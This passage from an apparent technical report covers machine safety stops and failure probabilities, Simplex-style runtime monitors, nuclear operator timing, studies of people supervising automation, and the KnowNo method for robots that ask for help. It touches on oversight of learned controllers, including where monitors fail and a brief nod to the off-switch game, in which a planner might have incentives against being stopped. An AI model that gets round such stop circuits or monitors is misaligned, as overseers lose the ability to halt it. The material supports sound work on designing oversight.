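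A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 m/s that takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 m/s² covers 0.45 m before the brakes act and 0.75 m while they do, or 1.2 m in all. If the stop command crosses a network with a half-second delay, the robot covers another 0.75 m. To stop within the original 1.2 m despite the delay, it would have to drive at about 1.05 m/s, 30 percent slower.

A remote stop button also adds the time that the supervisor takes to notice the danger and press the button. If that takes 1.5 seconds, the robot needs 4.2 m to stop. The person in its path may also be walking towards it, and DGUV gives 1.6 m/s as the speed that designers assume. For the robot to stop in time, a scanner on it would have to detect this person 3.3 m away, while a remote supervisor would have to react when the person was 9.5 m from the robot. In a warehouse, people step out from behind racks much closer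 than that. A remote button is useful for halting a robot that is heading for the wrong place or for keeping a stopped one where it is, but the operator cannot count it as protection against collisions.

Braking performance also has to be measured on the actual machine, because manufacturers can supply only standard values. If worn brakes or a wet floor reduce the deceleration to 1.0 m/s², the distance increases from 1.2 m to almost 1.6 m. Speed matters even more, because braking distance grows with its square. At 0.25 m/s, the usual limit while a technician programs a robot arm at close quarters, the same formula gives about 10 cm.

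### How often the stop fails

For a stop that people rarely need, engineers use the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not work when called upon. The failures that count are dangerous and undetected. If a relay contact welds shut, for example, the button has no effect, and nobody finds out until the next test or the next emergency. Such a failure begins, on average, halfway between two tests and lasts until the second one. The average probability of failure is therefore approximately:

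(dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval) / 2

With one such failure per million hours and a yearly test, the probability is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044, or one failed stop in about 230. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, groups these probabilities into four *safety integrity levels*. Level 1 runs from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each further level is ten times stricter, so 0.0044 is in the range of level 2. Testing the same hardware monthly would lower the probability to 0.0004, in the range of level 3, if each test reveals every dangerous failure. With yearly tests, a quarry with 40 trucks that each need their stop once a year would still have one failed stop about every six years.

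A protective stop that operates all day needs another measure, dangerous failures per hour, because the next demand will probably come before the next test. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* gives rates of 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ for one robot's protective stop (level 2) and 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ for its emergency stop (level 3). By these figures, which are the manufacturer's own, the stops would fail dangerously about once in 5.6 million and 35 million hours, respectively. The relay with one failure per million hours would reach only level 1 by this measure, so a buyer who reads "level 2" needs to know which measure it refers to.

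To earn a level, designers need a good number and must also show that the hardware tolerates faults, that its self-checks find enough of the dangerous failures, and that their development process controls errors in the specification and the software. For robots, DGUV cites level 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1, which means no single fault may disable the function. This usually requires two channels that check each other.

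Adding a second channel reduces the risk by less than you would expect from multiplying the two failure probabilities. If two such relays failed independently, the chance of finding both failed would be about 0.00003. But if 5 percent of failures affect both relays at once, because of overheating or a bad production batch, these shared failures alone contribute 0.0002.

### Keeping the stop out of the software

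Shared failures are the main reason to separate the stop from the software that drives the machine. Suppose the robot's planning software also processes the stop command. If the planner freezes, the robot keeps driving and does not respond to the stop command. If half of all emergencies begin with a frozen planner, the stop fails in at least half of them, even though its relay has a failure probability of 0.0044. The formula is valid only if the cause of the emergency does not also disable the stop.

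DGUV notes that the program control a robot uses for production normally does not meet the safety requirements, so the robot needs an independent protection system that takes priority over it. The same separation addresses part of the worry behind the off-switch game, because a stop circuit that the planner cannot access will cut the power regardless of the planner's incentives.

Separate software is not enough if both systems share a power supply, a clock or a sensor. An engineer has to trace the whole path from the sensor or button to the brake and ask what else could fail along with each part.

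### Switching before it is too late

A plain stop circuit reacts to a button or a light curtain. *Runtime assurance* adds a monitor that tracks the machine's position, speed and often its next planned action, and switches control to a backup before an accident becomes unavoidable. In one common form, the Simplex architecture, the main controller can be arbitrarily complex and may include a neural network. Engineers verify only the monitor, the switch and the simpler backup controller, and they don't have to repeat that work when the main controller changes.

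The hard part is deciding when to switch. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states in which no accident has happened yet from states in which the machine can still prevent one. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to switch while the backup can still prevent an accident. For the warehouse robot, this means switching 1.2 m from an obstacle, plus a margin for the distance it travels between the monitor's checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to calculate the margin from the fastest rate at which the machine's state can change and the time between checks. At ten checks a second, the robot moves 0.15 m between checks, so the monitor should switch at 1.35 m.

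For simple machines, engineers can compute the set of recoverable states in advance. For complex machines this may be infeasible, so the monitor repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre during operation and switches to it when the simulation barely succeeds. This method adapts better to a changing environment, but small errors in the model matter more the longer the simulated manoeuvre lasts.

Runtime assurance can also protect a machine from its human operator. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. One rescue shows that the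 mechanism can work under real conditions, but not how often it does.

The developers of that system ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third, an order that may seem backwards. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The engineers concluded from this that pilots would not regard an intervention as a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A wider margin would guard better against errors in the model, but it would also cause more unwanted interventions, which could lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection.

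A cautious backup has a similar drawback in robots. If engineers can certify recovery from only a small set of states, the monitor will interrupt the main controller often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarge that set by choosing among several backups according to the situation. In their tests of path tracking for mobile robots, the Simplex architecture kept the robots safe under injected faults and shielded a main controller trained by imitation.

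These guarantees depend on an accurate model and an isolated monitor. If the robot's monitor assumes dry-floor braking and switches at 1.35 m, the robot will hit the obstacle on the wet floor, where it needs almost 1.6 m. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a monitor can be trusted only if it is properly isolated and its check is sufficient for safety. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the same computer also runs the monitor and the backup, a crash of that computer would require a separate safeguard.

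### Nuclear plants and the first 30 minutes

The nuclear industry decides what to automate partly by comparing the time available with the time people need. When a serious fault develops quickly, automatic systems shut down the chain reaction and start the cooling. Designers are not allowed to rely on operators for an initial period. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, puts this period at about 30 minutes. The automatic systems need enough capacity, in cooling water for example, to work without operators for that long.

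WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, also specifies 30 minutes for reactors but counts from the event that starts the fault, whereas ONR counts from when the operators are made aware of it. If the first alarm comes five minutes after a pipe breaks, ONR's period ends five minutes later than WENRA's. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests minimums of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions out in the plant, and expects a justification for each reactor design. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is a new edition out for consultation, so the UK wording may change.

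The 30 minutes allow time for diagnosis, because a power reactor is complex and can fail in many ways, and an operator who misreads the fault may make it worse. The figure is a cautious design assumption, not a measured reaction time. Operators may act sooner, but a safety case that relies on early action needs a specific justification, and WENRA also expects clear procedures that staff practise regularly in a full-scope simulator. Under the UK principles, operators can start a safety system by hand but should not be able to cancel its correct action. The F-16 pilot, by contrast, can cancel an automatic pull-up, presumably because a false one can itself be dangerous.

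The 30-minute rule applies only to the faults that a plant is designed to withstand. Studies of severe accidents use best estimates of what operators can do. Organizations that run simpler facilities may argue that the rule should not apply to them.

Another guide from ONR shows the same allocation on a smaller scale, with two alarms on one measurement. The "High" alarm indicates an undesirable drift within the normal range, which the operator can correct. The "High High" alarm indicates that a fault has pushed the plant out of that range, and a safety system responds automatically.

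A fleet operator can use the same method without adopting the 30-minute figure. Engineering models give the time before harm occurs, and task analysis or simulation gives the time a person needs to respond. For the haul truck whose controller needs 20 seconds to read a scene, the safety case should not rely on remote staff to act during those 20 seconds, and the truck must be able to stay in its safe state until someone answers.

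### When standing still is dangerous

A robot in a warehouse aisle can usually stop safely where it is, but the safe state for a train in a tunnel depends on what has gone wrong. If a fire breaks out on board, stopping leaves the passengers in smoke and far from an exit, so it is usually better to continue to the next station or into the open. If the train has derailed, it has to stop where it is. A single stop button doesn't distinguish between these situations, so either the driver or the control system has to be able to tell them apart.

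An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, but its backup controller can make it circle clear of terrain and other traffic, much as a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. Circling uses fuel and requires working flight controls, so this safe state lasts only for a limited time. The framework also needs to specify who chooses where to land, and by when.

A driverless car that loses a sensor halfway across a junction at 3 m/s could stop within a couple of metres, but another vehicle might then hit it from the side. If it has 12 m left to cross, leaving the junction takes four seconds, and the right choice depends on whether the remaining sensors are good enough for that long. It is better to deal with the problem before the car enters. Hobbs and colleagues call a control action *viable* if it leaves a safe action available afterwards, and by this test the car should wait until its exit is clear. Moving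 on can be the wrong choice, as it was when a Cruise robotaxi tried to pull over after hitting a pedestrian.

For every situation inside the operating envelope, the designers have to name a safe state that the machine can reach using whatever equipment still works, and work out how long it can stay there.

### Who may restart the machine

It is reasonable to let any worker stop a job but only a few people restart it, because a wrong restart can do far more harm than a needless stop. ISO treats stopping, resetting and restarting as separate steps, and no one can restart the machine until someone has reset the stop. Releasing the emergency button must not set a robot moving.

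Whoever can establish that the danger has passed should have the authority to restart the machine. After a protective stop, the machine can restart itself if its sensors cover the whole danger area and show that the person who triggered the stop has left. If someone could be standing out of the sensors' view, a person has to check the area and then reset the stop. When nobody knows why the machine stopped, or when a monitor has overridden the main controller, a technically qualified person who is not responsible for output, rather than a shift manager with a production target, should find the cause before the machine restarts.

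The F-16 system is an exception. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground, because continuing an unneeded pull-up would create a new hazard. A machine that resumes automatically also needs a limit on how often it may try. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that repeated attempts add wear, contact and delay. Permission to restart does not transfer the responsibility that comes with running the plant. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, the licence holder cannot delegate its prime responsibility for safety.

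### Hazards nobody listed, and learned perception

All these calculations start from a list of hazards. The warehouse robot's stopping distance protects a person in front of it. If nobody thought of a load that slides off under hard braking, the analysis will favour stronger brakes, which make that accident more likely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that design, testing and verification cannot guarantee that a machine with learned components will behave only in ways its designers anticipated. It proposes adding a Simplex-style monitor, but this too checks only the limits that someone wrote down.

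The formula for failure on demand accounts for broken parts but not for errors that a learned perception system makes while all its parts are working. A neural network that fails to detect a kneeling person may fail again whenever the scene recurs, and the yearly test of the stop circuit will not reveal this. If the monitor takes its list of obstacles from the same network, it will also miss the person, and the backup will not take over.

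A separate laser scanner reduces this risk because it reacts to any solid object in its field without classifying it. For the same reason, it stops the robot for cartons as well as people, and dust or heavy rain may trigger it outdoors. It can also miss anything above or below its beam. An operator who tires of the false stops may shrink the scanner's field or let the neural network decide when to stop, and the stop then depends on learned perception again.

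Component failure rates also leave out much of what people do with the equipment. DGUV lists bypassed safeguards among the causes of robot accidents. Its guide warns that the red emergency button does nothing on a portable control panel that a technician has unplugged and put aside. Someone who reaches for it in an emergency will lose the seconds that the stopping-distance calculation was meant to allow.

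## Experiments with people who supervise automation

A human check on a machine works only if the person notices a wrong decision in time and replaces it with a better one. Researchers can measure this by staging a fault and counting how many people correct it in time. Most of the experiments below involve drivers, because several carmakers already sell automation that a person must supervise.

### The ironies of automation

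Much of this research tests a hypothesis from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Many of these tasks arise when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but automation has taken away the daily practice that maintains that skill.

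Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may control the process like a novice. When the readings then swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Operators also need time to learn what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over from automation in an emergency doesn't have that time.

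Her claim about attention is stronger. She concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

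Bainbridge based these claims on earlier studies and experience of industrial plants, and did not test them together. They imply that more automation should improve results while it works but worsen recovery when it fails. She also expected the most reliable systems to need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Taking over after a warning

Responding to a machine's alert is easier than spotting the problem unaided. Driving researchers measure *takeover time*, which runs from the warning, or from when the hazard appears if there is no warning, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, in which a haul truck at 40 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres.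 Averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Part of this spread comes from how much time the experimenters gave drivers to take over. In studies that compared two time budgets, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the longer one. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise gives average takeover times of 1.14 seconds for a 3-second budget and 3.04 seconds for a 7-second budget. Drivers therefore used 1.9 of the 4 additional seconds and kept the rest as a margin. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their position before they take the wheel.

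A fast takeover can therefore be a bad sign. Several studies found that drivers braked or steered hazardously when they had little time. A newer systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), repeats the earlier conclusion that drivers given more time generally take over more slowly but better.

The averages also leave out anyone who never responded. If 95 of 100 drivers respond after an average of 2.7 seconds and the other five hit the obstacle, the reported average is still 2.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents depend on the extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, and decline to use their data to calculate how much time drivers need to respond safely. A mine that set its controllers' deadline at 2.72 seconds, or at twice that, would be misusing the average.

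### When the machine gives no warning

A machine can't warn its supervisor about a hazard it has not detected. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied this case at Volvo Cars in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, using three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of the experiments, 76 drivers supervised a car that steered and braked for them while it followed another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lane and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car in the road, about 60 metres or three seconds ahead. The automation did not respond, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 39 percent.

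The drivers knew that the automation had limits. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis of the same 76 people, reports that 60 had received detailed classroom training and the other 16 written instructions. The training emphasised that drivers had to intervene when needed and mentioned objects in the lane as an example. Drivers got a reminder if they looked away repeatedly or for long. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but they crashed about as often as the rest.

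Afterwards, 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Unlike the safety driver in the Tempe collision, who was looking away, the track drivers saw the object and waited for the car to deal with it. A camera that checks where supervisors are looking would not have detected a problem at that moment.

Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. But the experimenters asked about trust after the event, and a driver who has just hit something may explain the crash by saying they trusted the car. Visual attention, which was measured before the event, showed a similar pattern. Of the drivers who crashed, 70 percent had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour.

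The result supports only part of Bainbridge's hypothesis. Thirty minutes is too short for driving skill to decay, and the reminders largely kept the drivers' eyes on the road. The drivers failed because, after the car had done everything right for half an hour, they had come to expect that it would continue to do so.

### Routine performance against recovery

A 2014 meta-analysis tested the wider prediction by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over later functions in the sequence from gathering information to acting, or did more within one of them. The original papers seldom reported the size of their effects, so the analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means every step towards more automation improved the result, and −1 means every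 step made it worse.

A higher degree of automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (a correlation of +0.51), but worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, also declined with more automation (−0.29). These correlations indicate the direction and consistency of the effect, but not how much worse people performed when they had to take over.

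Six of the experiments compared software that only informs the person with software that also chooses an action. For these, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for recovery. The second figure is based on at most six experiments, so its exact value means little, but it is still useful for deciding how much authority to give the software. For example, haul truck software could outline an object and show its distance, or it could also recommend driving on. The recommendation would probably speed up routine work but leave the controller less prepared for a software failure. The analysts think choosing an action keeps a person aware of the situation, and they advise keeping people involved in choices wherever recovery is a serious concern. They found no degree of automation low enough to improve routine performance without making recovery worse.

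This advice matters much more for an aircraft or a chemical process that someone has to stabilise while it keeps running than for a machine that can reach a safe state alone and stay there. If a truck can brake and wait for an hour, its controller doesn't need to recover quickly, and the operator can accept the gains from automation in routine operation.

In a debate about such predictions, Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis's criteria for selecting studies were reasonable. But they doubt that anyone can deduce how people will perform in a complex system from experiments of this kind, because they consider complex systems different in kind from simple ones and essentially unpredictable. They would rather develop design principles from observations in complex settings. A mine can reasonably use the meta-analysis as a warning about what to look for in its own control room,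 but it cannot use the coefficients to predict how its controllers will perform.

### Automation bias and false alarms

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person does nothing because the machine raised no alert. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's wrong advice. The Volvo drivers made an error of omission although the evidence was in plain view. The 2026 Straits Times column *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives examples of errors of commission, including students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency.

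False alarms lead to the opposite mistake, in which people dismiss correct warnings. Suppose a camera system detects 99 percent of people lying in a robot's path and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless scenes. If one scene in 10,000 has a person in the path, a million scenes produce 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A supervisor who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99 percent of the time and learn from experience that dismissing alarms works.

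Making the camera system less sensitive reduces false alarms but also misses more people, and a supervisor who has come to rely on the alarms is unlikely to notice the misses. The F-16 engineers faced the same trade-off when they chose the point at which the aircraft would pull up automatically. The absence of an alarm can also mislead a supervisor when automation hides a fault by compensating for it. A truck's steering software might correct for a tyre that is losing pressure until it can correct no further, and then hand over a vehicle that is already hard to control. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and also monitor unusual movements in what they control.

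### When a person and an AI decide together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, compiled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74 percent of unassisted people. But the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two was better alone.

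Combinations of people and AI did better when the people already outperformed the AI. They often fell short on decisions and showed more promise in creative work, according to MIT Sloan (2024), the researchers' own business school. The result for decisions is the relevant one here because supervising machinery consists mostly of making them.

A supervisor who improves the results of an error-prone machine can worsen those of a more accurate one. Suppose, for example, that the supervisor catches half of a machine's errors but wrongly overrules 5 percent of its correct decisions.

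| Machine's errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors left after the check | Errors the check adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 50 | 25 | about 48 | about 73 |

At these rates, the check reduces errors only if the machine is wrong in more than about 9 percent of its decisions. As the machine improves, the supervisor must overrule it less often for the check to reduce errors.

Counting all errors equally can still give the wrong answer for a mine. At the quarry's costs from the theory above, the second supervisor prevents 25 accidents at $1,000,000 each and adds about 48 needless stops at $5,000 each, so errors increase but losses fall by more than $24 million. This assumes the supervisor can only stop trucks. If the supervisor can also cancel a correct stop and send a truck forward, some of the 48 added errors could cost $1,000,000 each. This strengthens the earlier case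 for letting supervisors stop machines freely but restricting who may release them.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same research group, suggests that newer AI has not changed the pattern. Across 1,955 results, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They again did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The results vary widely between experiments, so the average may not hold for any particular task. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI working alone. The others can show that AI helps people, but they can't show whether adding a person helps, which an institution that already has a capable machine needs to know.

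Companies are adding approvals. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to a Straits Times column. The column also cites an eight-month study at an American technology company in which generative AI raised productivity but led to mental fatigue and weaker decisions. The study covered office work and the column is a second-hand source, but a controller who approves hundreds of proposals in a shift could tire in the same way.

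### How many machines one person can supervise

The upper limit on how many machines one person can supervise depends on how long a machine can work unattended and how long each intervention takes. Researchers who study teams of robots call this limit the *fan-out*. If a robot works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, one person can supervise at most 10.5 / 0.5 = 21 robots.

The 30 seconds must include the time the supervisor takes to understand the robot's situation. If working out where the robot is and what it was doing takes another 30 seconds, the limit drops from 21 robots to 11. Bainbridge's operators, who arrived early to get a feel for the plant, had to understand the state of one process, while a fleet supervisor has to work out a new situation each time they switch robots.

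A supervisor at the limit is always busy, so the number of robots one person can supervise in practice is lower. If five robots each need one minute of attention in every 11, there is about a 36 percent chance that the supervisor is busy with another robot when one has an urgent problem. If those problems can't wait a minute, five robots are too many, even if the workload feels manageable.

Experiments give only weak support for the assumption, which operators often make, that more automation frees people to watch more machines. The 2014 meta-analysis included 12 experiments that measured how much work people felt they were doing. More automation reduced this workload in six, made no difference in four and increased it in two. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes similar disagreement among studies of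 partially automated cars. Some found that drivers' workload was no lower than in manual driving, and some found that drivers looked away from the road much more.

In one of the 18 experiments, people supervised several unmanned aircraft, and more automation did not measurably change their situation awareness. This result is mildly encouraging, but it does not establish how many aircraft one person can safely supervise. If an institution uses all the time automation saves to assign each supervisor more aircraft, it also uses up the attention that might have caught an error. It is therefore much easier to calculate how many aircraft a person can handle when intervening than how many they can watch and still notice problems nobody has flagged.

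### Remedies and the size of their effects

For takeover time, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same studies, which makes the differences easier to attribute to the remedy.

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual warning alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
| No handheld device | 1.33 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
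| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| A takeover that the driver could anticipate | 0.54 seconds faster |
| A warning that indicates where the hazard is | Close to zero |

The figures for sound, vibration and anticipation come from five or fewer studies each. Still, the cheapest measures do well, such as replacing a silent flashing icon with a sound or banning phones at the control room desk.

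Warning time matters because a person who responds quickly may still respond badly. Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier reviews that judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds apparently adequate. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), a simulator study, concluded that drivers are generally unsuitable as monitors if they have to detect a malfunction by comparing what the car does with what it should do. It recommends warning drivers before the car enters a bend, but notes that they often ignore warnings.

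*Practice* has a measured effect only within a single experiment, where a driver who has taken over once is a second faster the next time. This does not show whether the effect lasts six months. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator where this is impractical. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally for the same reason. Operators cannot rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis exposed people to automation failures during training, although an earlier study had found that doing so affects how they perform with automation.

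*Showing the machine's state or uncertainty* is often proposed, but these experiments give it little support. Zhang and colleagues found that lights at the edge of the driver's view, which indicated the status of the automation or the surroundings, had almost no effect on takeover time. The 2014 analysis found no sign that better displays improved recovery, but it had too few studies to rule out an improvement. Neither result covers displays that show how likely the machine is to be wrong. Such a display could help people decide where to look if the machine's confidence is calibrated. If the machine is confident but wrong, the display will direct attention away from the error.

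*Asking for the person's judgment before showing the machine's* is meant to stop the machine's proposal from shaping the person's answer. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath that indicates a drawback. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer added to their workload, and the whole system performed worse than it did without the computer. She doesn't say how much worse. The method makes most sense for slow decisions with serious consequences, such as whether to restart a conveyor. If forming an independent view takes a minute and checking a proposal takes 20 seconds, using this method for every question would require three times as many controllers.

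Reminders and instructions were least effective at preventing the most serious failure. In the Volvo experiment, they kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either not rely on the driver or make it clear beyond doubt that the driver must take an active part. In a control room, the second option means giving operators real decisions to make throughout the shift, which conflicts with the usual reason for buying the automation.

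### What carries over to a long shift

Supervisors perform better in these experiments than they would on a night shift, partly because they know that somebody is watching them and many soon learn what kind of event to expect. Of the 129 takeover studies, 92 tested the same people in several conditions, so many of the measured responses came from people with recent practice. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020) notes that researchers need repetitions to get a reliable estimate, but that participants who see the same few failures repeatedly may become highly practised at handling them.

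The Volvo drivers met one hazard in 30 minutes. If a quarry controller answers 30 questions an hour and one in 1,000 involves a real danger, the controller would meet a danger only about once every 33 hours, or roughly once in four eight-hour shifts. Between dangers, "proceed" would be the right answer about 1,000 times.

Other features of the experiments may make supervisors look worse than they would at work. Most of the 18 experiments on degrees of automation used students with no experience of the task, whereas a controller may know the haul road well. The three experiments with experts showed the same trade-off, which suggests that expertise doesn't remove it, but three is a small number. Nearly all the takeover studies used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, so drivers may feel less need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues trust the direction of simulator effects more than their size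 in seconds.

The newer studies have not closed these gaps. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), an experiment on risk, automation failures and trust, had 40 participants and drives of about 15 minutes. Such sessions are too short to test whether skills decay, which is the part of Bainbridge's hypothesis that matters most to an institution planning to employ supervisors for years. None of the driving experiments described here put the supervisor in a distant control room. A remote supervisor cannot feel or hear the vehicle and sees it through a delayed picture, so they would probably take longer to respond than the drivers in these experiments.

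The Volvo crash rate also shouldn't be used to estimate *h*, the chance that a person's answer is harmful. The drivers had to notice a problem that nobody had pointed out, while the quarry's controllers answer a direct question about an object already on their screen. Controllers should fail less than 28 percent of the time, but they can still be wrong, as a remote worker was when answering a robotaxi's request for help in Austin.

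An operator can measure its own *h* by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the controllers' ordinary questions. About 660 such scenes without a harmful answer would show with 95 percent confidence that *h* is below the quarry's limit of 0.0045. Dangerous scenes should be rare enough that controllers do not start to expect them, so the test must be spread over months. Bainbridge warned that people who see artificial failures too often will stop trusting the machine, so the staff also need to know that the scenes are tests of the control room and not faults in the trucks.

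## Tests of robots that ask for help

To test whether a robot is unsure in the cases it would get wrong, researchers can give it tasks with known right answers and check whether it asks for help on the ones it would otherwise have failed. They also have to count how often it asks, because a robot that asked about everything would pass this test.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. In the paper's example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The metal bowl could start a fire, so the robot should ask which one the person means.

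The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The software then presents the options to the model as a lettered multiple-choice question and scores each option by the probability the model assigns to its letter. Scoring whole sentences would work less well, because the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length.

The scores may be badly calibrated. *Conformal prediction* gets round this by checking how the model scored the right answer in earlier cases. Suppose a warehouse robot has four possible actions, and the operator wants the right one to be among those it keeps in 90 percent of cases:

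1. Staff mark the right action in 99 example scenes and note the score the model gave it.
2. They sort the 99 scores and take the tenth lowest, say 0.20, as the cut-off.
3. In a new scene, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.20.
4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The 99 scores divide the scale into 100 intervals, and the score of the right action in a new scene is equally likely to fall in any of them. Ten of the intervals are below the cut-off, so the robot has a 10 percent chance of discarding the right action.

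| Action | Score in scene 1 | Score in scene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the pallet to bay A | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Take it to bay B | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Take it to the loading dock | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Leave it | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Result | Asks: bay A or bay B? | Goes to bay A |

For a 95 percent target, the cut-off would be the fifth-lowest score, perhaps 0.08. The robot would then keep three actions in scene 1 but still act alone in scene 2.

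### What the guarantee covers

The 90 percent is an average over cases from the same source as the calibration examples. It holds even if the model's scores are poor, because poor scores lead to a lower cut-off, which makes the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E over A and B, the plans still met the 85 percent target, but the robot would have asked for help in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent.

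Meeting the target on average does not guarantee performance in any single case. If 90 percent of scenes are clear and 10 percent are dusty, a robot that keeps the right action in every clear scene and discards it in every dusty one still meets the target. An operator worried about dust has to calibrate the robot separately on dusty scenes.

An unrepresentative set of examples can also put the cut-off in the wrong place. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter internal target, which gave them 99 percent confidence that the cut-off was good enough. Labelling took 1.5 hours for single decisions and about four hours for sequences. The same method would need at least 1,840 examples to limit errors to 2.5 in 1,000 decisions, as in the quarry example, with the same confidence. With that minimum number, the cut-off would be the lowest score that any right answer received, so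 the robot would probably ask for help often.

KnowNo also counts all mistakes equally, so putting an apple in the wrong bin matters as much as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. The operator sets an error rate and accepts however many questions follow, even when the controllers are busy. The cost-based rule in the theory section would raise the threshold for asking at those times. KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, and that the robot has a correct list of the objects around it and can carry out the action it chooses.

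### Success and help rates

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked for help and with Simple Set, a simpler method that adds options in order of their raw scores until the scores add up to a target. They adjusted Simple Set to plan about as well as KnowNo to see which method needed more help.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
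| Sorting toy food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen tasks (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

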